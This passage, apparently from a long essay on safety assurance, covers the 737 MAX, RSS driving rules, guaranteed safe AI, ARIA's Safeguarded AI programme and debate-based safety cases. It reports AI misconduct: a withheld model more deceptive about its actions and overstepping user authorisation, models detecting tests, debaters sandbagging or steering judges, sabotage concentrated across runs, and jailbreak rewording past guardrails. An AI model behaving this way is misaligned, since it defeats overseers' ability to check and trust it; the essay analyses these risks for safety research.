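China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash. Britain, Australia, Singapore and the European Union followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it had no basis to ground the aircraft. Canada acted on 13 March, and the United States did so a few hours later. The FAA said it had been waiting for data that linked the two crashes, and the regulators who acted first had little direct evidence about the second one. But waiting for that data made sense only if the aircraft could be presumed safe, and other countries no longer thought it could. Most of them had previously accepted American certification with few checks of their own.

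The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and activates only once each time they show that the nose is too high, and pilots can overpower it. Pilots must also train for an MCAS failure in a simulator. American certification alone no longer satisfied everyone. European regulators did their own review before approving the aircraft in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

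The crashes complicate Downer's argument without refuting it. The FAA still cannot judge every design, but it was supposed to learn whom to trust from engineers' gossip. Boeing employees did have doubts, and one wrote in a message that the aircraft was "designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys", but the regulator read this only after the crashes. Judging people works only if they can speak to the regulator without risking their careers. A law that Congress passed in December 2020 tried to protect designees from company pressure and gave the FAA a say in choosing them.

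### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. No one died, partly because the seats beside the panel were empty. Federal investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to allow a repair and put it back without its four bolts, and that nobody had recorded the removal.

Downer considers this failure unusually worrying because it was so ordinary. He contrasts it with accidents in which engineers had good reasons for a belief that turned out to be wrong. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) gives the example of an older 737 that lost 18 feet of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988. Its designers had divided the skin into small panels so that a tear would stop after a few inches, and they expected inspectors to find cracks long before that. Engineers have no similar uncertainty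 about the need for bolts. Downer allows that one incident is a small sample, but thinks it supports other accounts of Boeing's decline.

The FAA reacted much faster than in 2019, grounding 171 aircraft the next day. It also limited Boeing's production. Since 2019 it had issued the final safety certificate for every new MAX itself, and it did not let Boeing resume issuing some of them until September 2025. The travel website Kayak reported that use of its filter for avoiding the MAX rose fifteenfold that month, though that may still be few people if use was low before. Most travellers choose flights by price and time, so the fact that they still fly on the MAX is weak evidence that they trust it.

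### The chance that the argument is wrong

In all three cases, the chance that the assurance was mistaken mattered more than the risk it described, as Downer and Ramana argued about the AP1000 reactor. The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg gave the general formula in their 2010 paper *Probing the Improbable*. The total chance of a failure is

P(failure) = P(failure if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(failure if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

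Suppose experts calculate a one in a billion chance of disaster. There is a one in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. Then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The real risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the claimed figure. To justify a total close to one in a billion, the experts would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to well below one in a million, and few arguments warrant that much confidence.

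On the same numbers, one failure should reverse people's confidence in the argument. Its chance of being sound falls from 99.9 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, because a failure is a million times more likely if the argument is flawed. Downer makes the same point about Fukushima without the arithmetic. The accident should make us doubt Japan's assessment, even though the assessment could have been correct and the accident terrible luck.

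The weak point of this method is its estimate of the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. A system can be safe even when the argument for its safety is flawed. VIPER's proof was incomplete, yet nobody found a fault in the chip's design. Engineers also add safety margins and backups in case they are wrong. Assuming a high failure rate for flawed arguments can make almost anything look unsafe. The formula is therefore a better guide to where more work would help than to the actual risk. A second argument with different assumptions, or a backup that works even if the first argument fails, will usually help more than lowering the claimed probability of failure by another factor of ten.

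### Promising that nothing will happen

Jack Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, thinks that the industry lost the public's trust by promising that a release of radioactive material was too unlikely to worry about. He compares the industry with airlines. By his count, 488 major crashes since 1960 have killed 45,812 people, but the public still regards flying as safe. Airlines show every passenger what to do in a crash and fit planes with recorders designed to survive one. He believes that each nuclear accident set public trust back by decades because the industry had told people that accidents were not credible.

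His comparison is a useful challenge to anyone who advertises a very small probability, but it doesn't isolate the effect of honesty. People fly often and see that they arrive safely, and they can choose not to fly more easily than they can move away from a reactor. Aviation officials make absolute promises too. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, according to Downer, the head of the FAA told senators that "when we say an airline is safe to fly, it is safe to fly". Fukushima also didn't destroy trust everywhere, as the new orders for reactors showed. Devanney's view fits the public better than it fits governments, but bad news usually damages the public's trust whether or not anyone promised that it would never come.

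The promise does clearer harm by discouraging preparation. American guidelines from 2004 advised nuclear regulators to avoid phrases such as "I cannot guarantee" because they might alarm people. An official who cannot admit that an accident is possible will struggle to justify an evacuation drill. According to Downer, Japan's trade minister told an inquiry in 2012 that the nuclear regulator had rejected international disaster-response standards for fear they "would undermine public trust". When the lights went out at Fukushima, the operators had to borrow torches from nearby homes to read their gauges.

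## Proposals to make guarantees a condition of deploying AI, 2017 to 2026

The people who approved the Nimrod, the Fukushima plant and the 737 MAX relied on premises that few outsiders had examined. Some researchers want developers of risky AI systems to state such premises openly, and to prove from them that a system is safe, before anyone may use it. An early proposal of this kind came from the car industry.

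In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua published a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology that Intel bought that year. RSS is a class guarantee, meaning that any car that follows its rules, whoever built it, will never cause a collision if the stated assumptions hold.

The Mobileye researchers offered the rules partly as a way to win public acceptance. They estimated that human driving causes about one death per million hours, and assumed that people would accept machines only if they were a thousand times safer, at one death per billion hours. That rate resembles the limit that aircraft regulators had set for a single catastrophic failure condition. Demonstrating it on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to repeat the test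 whenever they changed the software.

### A safe distance

The simplest rule concerns a car that follows another in the same lane. It must stay far enough back to stop in time even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The minimum distance is

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − w²/2B

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car, *w* is the speed of the front car, and *t* is the time the rear car takes to respond. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at *a* during this time. After that, the rear car brakes at *b* or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than *B*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while responding, and the third gives the distance it then needs to stop. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers before it stops.

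Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² for half a second before it responds, then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². In the first half-second the rear car covers 15.4 metres and reaches 31.5 metres per second, and it needs another 124 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.3 metres. The rear car must therefore start at least about 83 metres behind the front car (15.4 + 124 − 56.3).

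The proof for a whole journey is an induction, like the one for the traffic lights. While the gap is larger than *d*, the car may drive freely. When the gap shrinks to *d*, the car must brake, and the formula ensures that it can stop in time.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 83 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 125 m |
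| The rear car takes a full second to respond | 111 m |
| The front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once | 139 m |
| The front car never brakes harder than 5 m/s² | 49 m |
| Neither car can brake harder than 3 m/s² | 31 m |

A car with worn brakes or a heavy load might brake at only 3 m/s². If it followed at 83 metres, it could hit the stationary car in front at almost 16 metres per second (57 km/h). The guarantee would not cover that car. A slippery road is less of a problem for the formula if it affects both cars equally.

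Somebody has to choose these numbers, and cautious values produce long gaps. The two-second rule gives a gap of only 60 metres at this speed, so other drivers would often move into a gap of 83. Assuming that the car in front never brakes harder than 5 m/s² would make the self-driving car less of a nuisance, but the guarantee would then fail in the emergencies where people need it most. Like the Census Bureau's choice of epsilon, this is a decision about how much risk to accept, which mathematics cannot settle.

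Other RSS rules cover cutting in, right of way and places where the view is blocked. A car must also avoid an accident that someone else is about to cause, if it can do so without causing another. Together the rules guarantee that the car will not be to blame for a collision. This is weaker than guaranteeing that it won't have one, which a passenger might reasonably care about more.

The rules also assume that the car knows where everything is. To meet that assumption, the Mobileye researchers proposed three separate sensing systems that take a majority vote. If each makes a dangerous mistake one time in 100,000, and the mistakes are close to independent, at least two will be wrong together about three times in ten billion. Engineers could then test each system on about 100,000 examples instead of a billion. Butler and Finelli had objected to this kind of shortcut in 1993, because no feasible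 test can confirm that the systems are independent enough. Independence is more plausible here, since a camera and a radar differ more than two programs written from the same specification, but it remains part of the trusted base.

Regulators and standards bodies mostly adopted the approach of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) without its numerical values. In China, an industry alliance for intelligent transport issued an RSS-based standard that took effect in 2020. That year the American road-safety regulator mentioned RSS in a request for comments on overseeing self-driving cars, but did not propose requiring it. In 2022 the engineers' association IEEE published standard 2846, which grew partly out of Intel's work on RSS. It lists the assumptions a model of safe driving must make, such as how hard other vehicles may brake, but does not set their values. United Nations rules on automated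 lane keeping set their own values.

Regulators can now use the IEEE standard to ask every manufacturer the same questions. The standard is much less informative for the public, because someone who hears that a car complies doesn't learn whether it would stay 83 metres back or 49. Nobody seems to have measured whether RSS made people more willing to accept self-driving cars, which was one of its purposes.

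### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guarantees for a much wider range of AI systems. A system would count as "guaranteed safe" if it came with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier would check the system, or each of its outputs, against the specification and produce a certificate that others could audit.

The definition adds three conditions. The specification must express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

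The last condition is very demanding, though more so for some tasks than others. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Programmers can specify precisely that the new program must behave like the old one and lack certain kinds of security flaw. A household robot that must ensure "no harm comes to humans" is harder, because this is a goal that someone would still have to turn into a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI that designs interventions to stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems, which would need a model of both the climate and the ecosystems.

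They accept that a world model can be wrong, and give a simple way to allow for it. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a system proved safe in the model will be safe in reality for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose each step lasts an hour and ε is one in 10,000. The guaranteed probability of safety is then about 99.8 per cent over a day, but only about 42 per cent over a year. Guaranteeing 99 per cent over a year would require ε to be about one in a million.

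This is one reason they suggest deploying a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. They also want monitors for signs that the model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup that can take over, because switching off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway would itself be dangerous.

Requiring developers to show that an AI system is safe would keep it out of use while doubts remain unanswered, whereas requiring critics to show that it is dangerous leaves it in use until they succeed. The FAA faced a similar choice in March 2019, when it let the 737 MAX keep flying because it had no data linking the two crashes.

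Three of the arguments for the proposal concern trust. Regulators and the public could see the developer's assumptions and reject those they found unacceptable. States or companies that distrust one another could check a certificate for themselves, much as the parties to some nuclear treaties have been able to verify one another's conduct. Once the specifications and tools exist, verifying the next system should cost less, so developers would have less reason to skimp on safety. The last argument is the most speculative, because an AI system that takes on new tasks needs new specifications and a larger world model as well as a new proof, whereas a new version of a car's software may need only the proof.

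### Aircraft, reactors and bridges

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that some AI systems will soon be at least as critical to safety as aircraft and nuclear reactors, and should therefore meet standards at least as strict. The history of those industries supports putting the burden of proof on the developer, because manufacturers and operators must satisfy a regulator before anyone may use their machines.

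The same history gives less support to the idea that quantitative guarantees made those machines safe. Much of the reliability of airliners comes from slow changes in design and lessons from decades of accidents. AI developers release substantially different systems every few months, so what they learn from one may not apply to the next.

A supporter could reply that AI needs guarantees because the first serious accident might be catastrophic, so society shouldn't rely on learning from a long series of accidents. If so, AI is more like nuclear power than aviation, and calculated safety figures for reactors have been much harder to confirm. The comparison supports stricter assurance, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to provide it.

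Bridges are their most encouraging case. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Even if both figures are right, the first covers new bridges, while a modern rate for all bridges in use also includes many that have already stood for 50 years. Theory was also only one of several improvements, along with better steel and government inspections, which were often introduced after disasters. The United States began requiring regular inspections nationwide after the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River collapsed in 1967 and killed 46 people.

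The collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State is an example of a failure that theory missed. The bridge's designer, Leon Moisseiff, was a leading theorist of suspension bridges, but his calculations treated the wind as a steady sideways push. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, the deck began to twist in a moderate wind and fell into the water. Engineers now test models of long bridges in wind tunnels. They improved their theory partly in response to collapses, and the better theory made bridges safer.

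Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using redundancy, for instance by having several AI models screen the same input for malicious requests. As with aircraft hydraulic systems, the benefit depends on failures being independent, which is a particularly bad assumption here. Developers train many models on similar text, and an attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets past all of them.

### Viruses, chatbots and Mars landers

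Critics of the proposal mostly accept that formal verification works for software, but they doubt that it can prove much about an AI system's effects on the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) uses the example of the lander that put NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check its software for internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis cited in the paper attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to about 40 per cent.

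A proof that a drone could never crash or that a DNA synthesiser could never make smallpox would be very valuable, so he also argues that companies would probably already have some such proofs if they were practical. This is a fair point about the past, but proofs are becoming easier to write as AI systems learn to write them. They still require a world model, however.

DNA synthesis became the main point of dispute. Machines that assemble DNA to order could help someone build a dangerous virus, and Dickson doubts that anyone could prove a given sequence harmless. To predict exactly what a new virus would do, he writes, scientists would have to simulate years of its behavior inside a human body. In 2022, they could simulate little more than 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Scientists also lack the starting data. By 2024,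 Google's researchers had mapped about a millionth of one human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes, and mapping a whole brain in the same detail would take a million times as much.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose both a narrow guarantee, that a machine provably cannot make certain pathogens, and a broader one. They describe the narrow version as achievable soon. The broader version appears in one of their worked examples, an AI "bioengineering agent" that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Its specification covers anything that could go into a pathogen or a toxic chemical. One reader overlooked this version and objected that Dickson was attacking a claim nobody had made. Dickson's objection is strong against the broader version. It is weak against the narrow one, where the specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, although a machine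 that passed that test could still make a virus that was not on the list.

The general reply to such criticism is that a world model can be cautious without being precise. It doesn't have to predict what a person will do if it allows for everything the person might do. RSS, for example, allows for any braking up to 8 m/s² by the driver in front, rather than predicting whether the driver will brake. Similarly, a screening system could refuse every sequence that might help a virus enter a human cell, without predicting the course of an illness.

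Caution of this kind rules out more useful actions as the situation becomes less predictable. The screening rule would also block some useful medicines. If RSS allowed for other drivers doing anything at all, it would have to keep cars parked, and even a parked car could be hit. A guarantee for a chatbot would have to account for everyone who might read its answers, and they might do almost anything with them. Dickson adds that nobody has a precise definition of misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have largely conceded this point, and now recommend the approach for fields that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, but not for making chatbots safe.

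Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, less convincingly, that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, an accurate world model must be possible, since the system would need one too. But a guarantee has to cover every harmful effect, which requires a more complete model than an attacker needs to find one plan that works.

Proponents' best reply to critics is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least states them. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, disagrees in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Speaking only for himself, he argues that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because the developer now has to convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time directly on what might go wrong and why.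 The two sides are closer than they sound, because a world model that experts can inspect is one way to record that work. They disagree over whether the proof that follows adds enough to justify the effort.

Hatfield-Dodds also says that even a small modern AI model contains billions of numbers, far too many for verification tools to handle. The proposal partly avoids this problem, because a verifier can check an AI system's output without explaining how the system produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays well. Checking that a chess move is legal is easy, but a safety specification is usually about consequences, and checking that a move will not lose the game can be as hard as playing well.

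He is also worried about researchers claiming too much, and the name "guaranteed safe" invites that. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, where a standard set of tests scores 2 and a proof that people can read and check for themselves scores 10. They say that strong guarantees need at least level 8. Yet their definition also includes an "asymptotic guarantee", which becomes reliable as the verifier gets more computing time but may come with no statement of how reliable it is when the verifier stops. Unlike researchers in the field, a minister or customer who hears that an AI system is "guaranteed safe" almost certainly won't understand the difference.

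*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) proved that no finite set of guardrails on an AI system can withstand every prompt an attacker might write, so developers cannot guarantee that theirs will. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Vassilev works, stresses that the proof does not show attackers how to find such prompts. Developers can still make attacks require more resources than most attackers have, by searching for weaknesses first and continually updating the guardrails, and can limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

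The result doesn't seem to rule out a narrower gatekeeper that checks precise actions. A component that blocks any command that would bring a car too close to the one in front can work whatever someone tells the car's voice assistant. But the result does mean that buyers should distrust any company that claims its chatbot can't be tricked, and should ask how quickly the company fixes new weaknesses and what an attacker could do in the meantime.

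### Britain's gatekeeper programme

The most serious attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, who was joint lead author of the 2024 proposal with Joar Skalse, designed the programme and ran it at first. ARIA promised quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

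In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed using powerful AI to help build the checks that AI-designed controllers must pass before deployment. Some AI systems would help human experts write a world model and a specification, and people would review every change. Others would search for a proof that a particular controller, such as one for an electricity grid, met the specification. A small verified proof checker would examine the proof. Only controllers that passed would go into use, so nobody would have to trust the AI that designed the controller or the AI that found the proof.

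In Dalrymple's example of a specification, the controller must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This rule settles the old ethical question of whether it is acceptable to harm a few people to save many, though it sounds uncontroversial. For example, a grid controller might be able to save hundreds of lives during a storm by moving a blackout from one district to another. It would fail the test if it was likely to cause a single death in the second district, because the specification does not weigh the lives saved against that death. Dalrymple expected such rules to need public deliberation, and planned for groups of stakeholders to decide which risks were acceptable and whether to deploy each system.

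In some designs the gatekeeper would keep working after the controller went into use. Before each action, it would check that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the check failed or took too long, the backup would take over, which would be safe because the previous check had established that it could recover. This argument also works by induction, and it is easier to prove because it doesn't require showing that the main controller is always right, only that its mistakes are recoverable.

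Dalrymple's larger aim was political. He hoped that a successful demonstration would produce a worldwide scientific consensus that people could get much of the benefit of the most powerful AI while using it only inside such systems. He modelled the choice facing companies and states as a game. Each would prefer to use powerful AI without restrictions if it expected the others to do so. But under some assumptions, they could all make an agreement to use gatekeepers that none would gain by breaking alone. He estimated that this would require the restrictions to last less than 15 years and the restricted AI to yield more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI during that time.

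Accepting 5 per cent means giving up as much as 95 per cent for over a decade. Parties might agree to that if they believed unrestricted AI could destroy them, but a company that thought the danger exaggerated would consider it a very bad deal, and a proof that gatekeepers work would not change its view of the danger. The certificates were meant to help with a different problem, that each party might suspect the others of cheating. Dalrymple wanted the checking tools open to everyone, so that rivals could confirm that one another's AI systems complied with international rules.

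### ARIA changes course

Frontier AI improved faster than the programme had assumed. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had been about to choose a team to train specialised AI for modelling and proof, but it cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed and put the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple thought ARIA would probably have chosen nobody, because general-purpose models were likely to acquire most of these abilities anyway.

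The programme also moved from power grids and other physical systems towards cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, many of which now run over the internet. DARPA's HACMS programme had already shown that verified software could resist skilled hackers, and Kathleen Fisher, who had started it, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. Software is also easier to verify than physical systems, because its specification can often describe how it interacts with other software without having to account for people or the weather.

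The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives a more political reason for the move. The original plan was to show that gatekeepers were a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA says the pace of progress has since falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Gatekeepers could have been a condition of access while a few organisations controlled the most dangerous systems and were willing to hold them back, but they offer much less protection once people can get the same abilities without going through one.

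Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI that it can't control, by helping people build verified software and hardware faster. This aim doesn't depend on agreement from AI companies or foreign governments. For example, a water company can install a verified firewall on its own and benefit even if an attacker's AI has no gatekeeper.

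The change is a setback for proposals to make guarantees a condition of deployment, but it doesn't show that the mathematics failed. ARIA stopped before anyone had tested the full gatekeeper plan on a working power grid. Some preparatory work went ahead. The start-up HASH, for example, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. But the plan depended on proofs being ready, and on powerful parties accepting them, before the most capable AI became widely available, and ARIA concluded that this was unlikely.

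Ammann now treats acceptance as a separate research problem. A proof, she writes, is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". A regulator who receives a certificate needs good reason to believe it describes the system in use, since a developer could prove one system safe and run another. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task in one respect, because they can visit a site and weigh the uranium. An AI developer may also want to prove something about a system without revealing how it works. Cryptographers do this with zero-knowledge proofs, but Ammann thinks these methods need further work before they can handle systems of this size.

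Even if a certificate solved both problems, the regulator would still have to judge the specification. Ammann expects people to focus on specifications as AI takes over writing proofs. She wants tools that expose hidden assumptions and generate awkward examples for people to consider, and institutions that affected people can hold to account. These aims are sensible, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and regulators took decades to settle what they would accept for aircraft.

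In the meantime, the programme hopes to persuade people by example. Its call for cybersecurity projects, open until 1 July 2026, offered money to teams that would build and verify critical software and to teams that would try to break it.

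## Safety cases and outside checks for frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

While ARIA was working out how to require proofs before powerful AI is used, the companies that build the most capable "frontier" models kept releasing them based on tests, safeguards and their own judgement.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to satisfy laws in California and the European Union that require developers to explain how they manage severe risks. The framework covers risks such as a model materially contributing to a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. Staff test what a model can do and compare the results with three tiers of risk. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives someone with basic technical training enough help to make a known threat.

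OpenAI bases its conclusion about each tier on all the evidence, not only the tests, and calls it a "holistic judgment." It treats a test result as a lower limit on the model's abilities, because users may find better ways to draw them out. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. This record is somewhat like seL4's list of assumptions, but OpenAI's account of the decision doesn't mention proofs.

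Tests can stop a release, as they did in September 2026, when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised. A model that behaved well only during tests would be harder to catch. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) warn that the most capable systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

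Developers will also find it harder to judge a model's answers as the model becomes more capable than the people who check them. Theory plays its most prominent role in a proposed solution to this problem.

### Two AI systems and a judge

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The paper sets out a safety case that a company might one day make for an AI research assistant. The assistant would work in a data centre with no outside connection. It might spend 12 hours on a question that would take people one or two weeks, then send back a research paper, after which the company would reset the data centre. The safety case has to show that the assistant won't sabotage the research, for instance by inventing results.

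Developers commonly train such systems by rewarding answers that people judge to be good, which doesn't work if people can't tell whether an answer is good. In debate, a second AI system looks for flaws in the first one's answer, and a judge decides which is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that proposes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The two systems argue about smaller and smaller details until they disagree only about which version of a software library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

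A dishonest debater can exploit this procedure by breaking an easy question into subclaims so difficult that neither side can find the false one, even if both know one exists. If the opponent can win only by identifying the false subclaim, the dishonest debater wins.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore change the rules. One debater, Alice, breaks her argument into subclaims, and the other, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins, so Alice gains nothing by making her argument impossible to follow.

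They prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she has a "stable" way of breaking the question into solvable parts. They also prove that an honest Bob, with computing power comparable to Alice's, can win on average against a dishonest Alice, whether or not her argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't greatly affect the conclusion. Suppose Alice's argument depends on 20 independent subclaims all being true. If each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the conclusion has a 98 per cent chance. If Bob gives each subclaim a 95 per cent chance, the conclusion's chance falls to 36 per cent. But if any 15 of the 20 would be enough, the conclusion is still more than 99.9 per cent likely on Bob's figures. The rules favour stable arguments, even though this means rejecting some fragile arguments that are correct.

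### What the theorems support

The safety case needs much more than these two results:

| What the company must show | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Two debaters with realistic computing power can reach a point where neither gains by changing strategy | A proof |
| Training has levelled off | Observation of the training |
| It has levelled off at the best strategies, with neither debater holding back | Mostly hope |
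| A short debate gives nearly the same answer as one that explores every argument | A proof, for stable arguments |
| A debate that explored every argument would usually reach the truth | Theoretical arguments and experiments with judges |
| The assistant stays honest once in use | Continued training |
| A few wrong answers can't do serious harm | Expert analysis of possible attacks, and a calculation |

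Buhl and colleagues published their sketch before the paper on Alice and Bob appeared. An early version of that paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the co-authors found and corrected the error. Researchers are still improving the rules of debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol with worst-case guarantees and the stronger result that a debater's best strategy doesn't depend on what the opponent does.

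The weakest premise is that neither debater holds back. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so a model could know a strong counterargument and never use it, and training would not teach its opponent to expect it. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting this but say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. They think this is the main obstacle, though they call that view "mostly a hunch". Even a theorem that honesty is the winning strategy doesn't show that training will produce an honest debater. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on supervising such systems should put learning at its centre.

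Researchers have begun to test the premise about judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. After reading a short debate between two AI systems, people picked the true one of two statements 57.6 per cent of the time, up from 41.3 per cent before. Hearing from a single AI adviser didn't help. Combining several judges' votes, with different weights, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

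Debate clearly helped, but even the best group was wrong in more than a third of cases, where random guessing would be wrong in half. AI judges benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, though that fall could be due to chance. The AI judges' results matter because Buhl and colleagues plan to train the assistant with AI systems that imitate human judges. The experiments only partly tested that plan, since the debates were just three turns long and did not use Alice and Bob's rules or debaters trained to win.

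Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when verdicts are correct, a debater can often choose among several winning arguments and use the choice to influence the judge about something else. In their mathematical model, a debater can slant its reports so slightly that it doesn't lose, while the information it passes on builds up over the rounds. An assistant could steer a laboratory towards one line of research with true statements. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with papers that are accurate but subtly misleading.

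The last premise depends on arithmetic and on isolating runs from each other. Suppose the assistant takes 10,000 actions in a run, at most one in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of 50 in one run is less than one in a billion billion. But a system that deliberately caused harm could concentrate its bad actions in a few runs. Fifty in one run and none in the next four still average ten per run. The safety case also fails if separate runs can cooperate, so the company resets the data centre each time.

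Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". It also applies only where a few mistakes are tolerable, and they doubt this will be true of the most dangerous systems. For now, the argument is useful because readers can see which premises have been proved and which haven't, a distinction that VIPER's advertisements concealed.

### A borrowed name

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI researchers for taking the term "safety case" from engineering without most of the practice. In industries such as nuclear power, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written about safety cases at deployment. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers reduced the hazards throughout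 development, not simply because the engines passed their tests.

For an AI model, a lifelong safety case would cover decisions made well before anyone tests the finished product. Developers might change the training to limit what the model learns about weapons. Managers might reject a new design because it would make the model's reasoning harder to follow. Feakins and colleagues also dispute the suggestion that arguments about a company's culture matter mainly for less capable systems. They think a safe organisation matters more as a system becomes more powerful and harder to understand.

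The main argument concerns why anyone should believe an AI safety case. Advocates point out that safety cases have worked in dangerous industries, but that record supports AI safety cases only if they use the methods those industries used. A regulator who trusted a document without those methods because it was called a safety case would be mistaken about what it contained.

Traditional safety cases assume that engineers know what the system is supposed to do, where its boundaries are and how it might fail. But developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it, often have no agreed right answers to test it against, and may depend on a model that another company can update without warning. For these reasons, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes safety cases that people continually update as they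 learn more. It includes formal methods among seven families of evidence, with others such as experiments, expert opinion and records from use.

This is a good reason not to copy an aircraft safety case line by line. But it makes the lifelong practice more important, because a document about a changing system goes out of date sooner. The debate sketch partly follows that practice, since training and checks continue after deployment, but it starts with a model that has already been built.

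The engineering tradition of safety cases has had failures, including the Nimrod aircraft. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks writing safety cases makes people reason worse and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development. They accept that a bad one can become "paper safety", an exercise in approving a decision already made.

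### Isolation that did not hold

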